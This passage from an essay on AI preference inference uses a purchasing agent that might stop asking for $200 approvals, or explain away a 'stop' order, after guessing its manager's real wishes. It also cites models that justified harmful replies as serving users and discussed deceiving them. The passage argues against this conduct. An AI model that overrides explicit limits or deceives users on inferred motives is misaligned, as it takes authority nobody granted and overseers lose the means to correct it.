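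The baseline is a bigger difficulty, because nobody can observe what the woman would have wanted without the agent, and a comparison with other people would give only an average. Kanwal and Tran also accept that "no intervention" is the wrong baseline when a person's present course includes addiction, discrimination or violence. For a teaching system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. The woman installed the agent to help with a habit, and a small enough budget would prevent it from doing so.

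A stricter rule avoids choosing among her possible preferences. Carroll and co-authors proposed that a system's policy should be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that this would often mean the system should do nothing. A budget at least permits some help, but somebody has to set its size, and that shouldn't be a company that profits from the change.

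### When a system decides that its overseers don't mean it

Suppose a firm requires its AI purchasing agent to get a manager's approval for any order above $200. The manager has approved forty requests in a row, each within seconds. Using a gap model, the agent might conclude that she says she wants to check orders but really wants it to place them without asking. The agent could be right, but if it stops asking, it gives itself authority that nobody granted, based on a guess about her motives.

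One reason to forbid this is that mistakes can be expensive. Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure, skipping the request saves the manager 1 unit of trouble, and an order that she would have stopped costs 50. The expected result of skipping is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55

so the agent should ask, even though it is probably right about her.

The 95 per cent may be too high. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Some of the reasoning discussed deceiving users for their own good. Such text may not show what produced a reply, but it suggests that training can skew a model's reasoning towards whatever earned a reward. If training rewards a system for finishing tasks, the system may similarly conclude that its overseers don't mean the rules that slow it down. A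 gap model would make this conclusion seem justified, because overseers' words and conduct do differ.

The overseer would also lose the means to correct the system. If the system treats "stop" only as evidence of what she wants, it can explain away a second "stop" as it did the first, by attributing the order to stress, a wish to look careful in front of her boss, or an interest in keeping her job. An instruction from someone with the authority to give it is a decision, and the system should follow it even when it is poor evidence of her motives.

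An inferred motive therefore shouldn't widen what a system may do. Explicit permissions should determine which actions are allowed, and the gap model should only help the system choose among them or give it a reason to ask. The purchasing agent could tell the manager that she has approved forty orders in a row and ask if she would like to raise the limit. If she raises it to $500, the agent's added freedom comes from her decision.

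This limit has weaknesses too. Following any instruction requires some guesswork about what the person means. A manager who says "buy whatever the team needs for Friday" doesn't mean a car, though her words don't exclude one. No sharp line separates interpreting an instruction from overriding it, but many cases are clear. If she has ruled something out, or has said that it needs her approval, an agent shouldn't treat a theory about what she secretly wants as permission. Doing less isn't always safe. An agent that silently holds back the payroll because it doubts that she meant to approve it could leave people unpaid, so it should ask her instead.

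Anthropic and OpenAI both leave their models room to interpret instructions while protecting human control. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI, and to express disagreement through legitimate channels. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gave them and asks models to consider the intention behind them. A model must still decide in each case whether it is interpreting an instruction or evading it, and it may favour the reading that lets it finish the job. Explicit permissions make such lapses easier to catch, because an auditor can compare the agent's orders with the $200 limit without working out what the manager really wanted.
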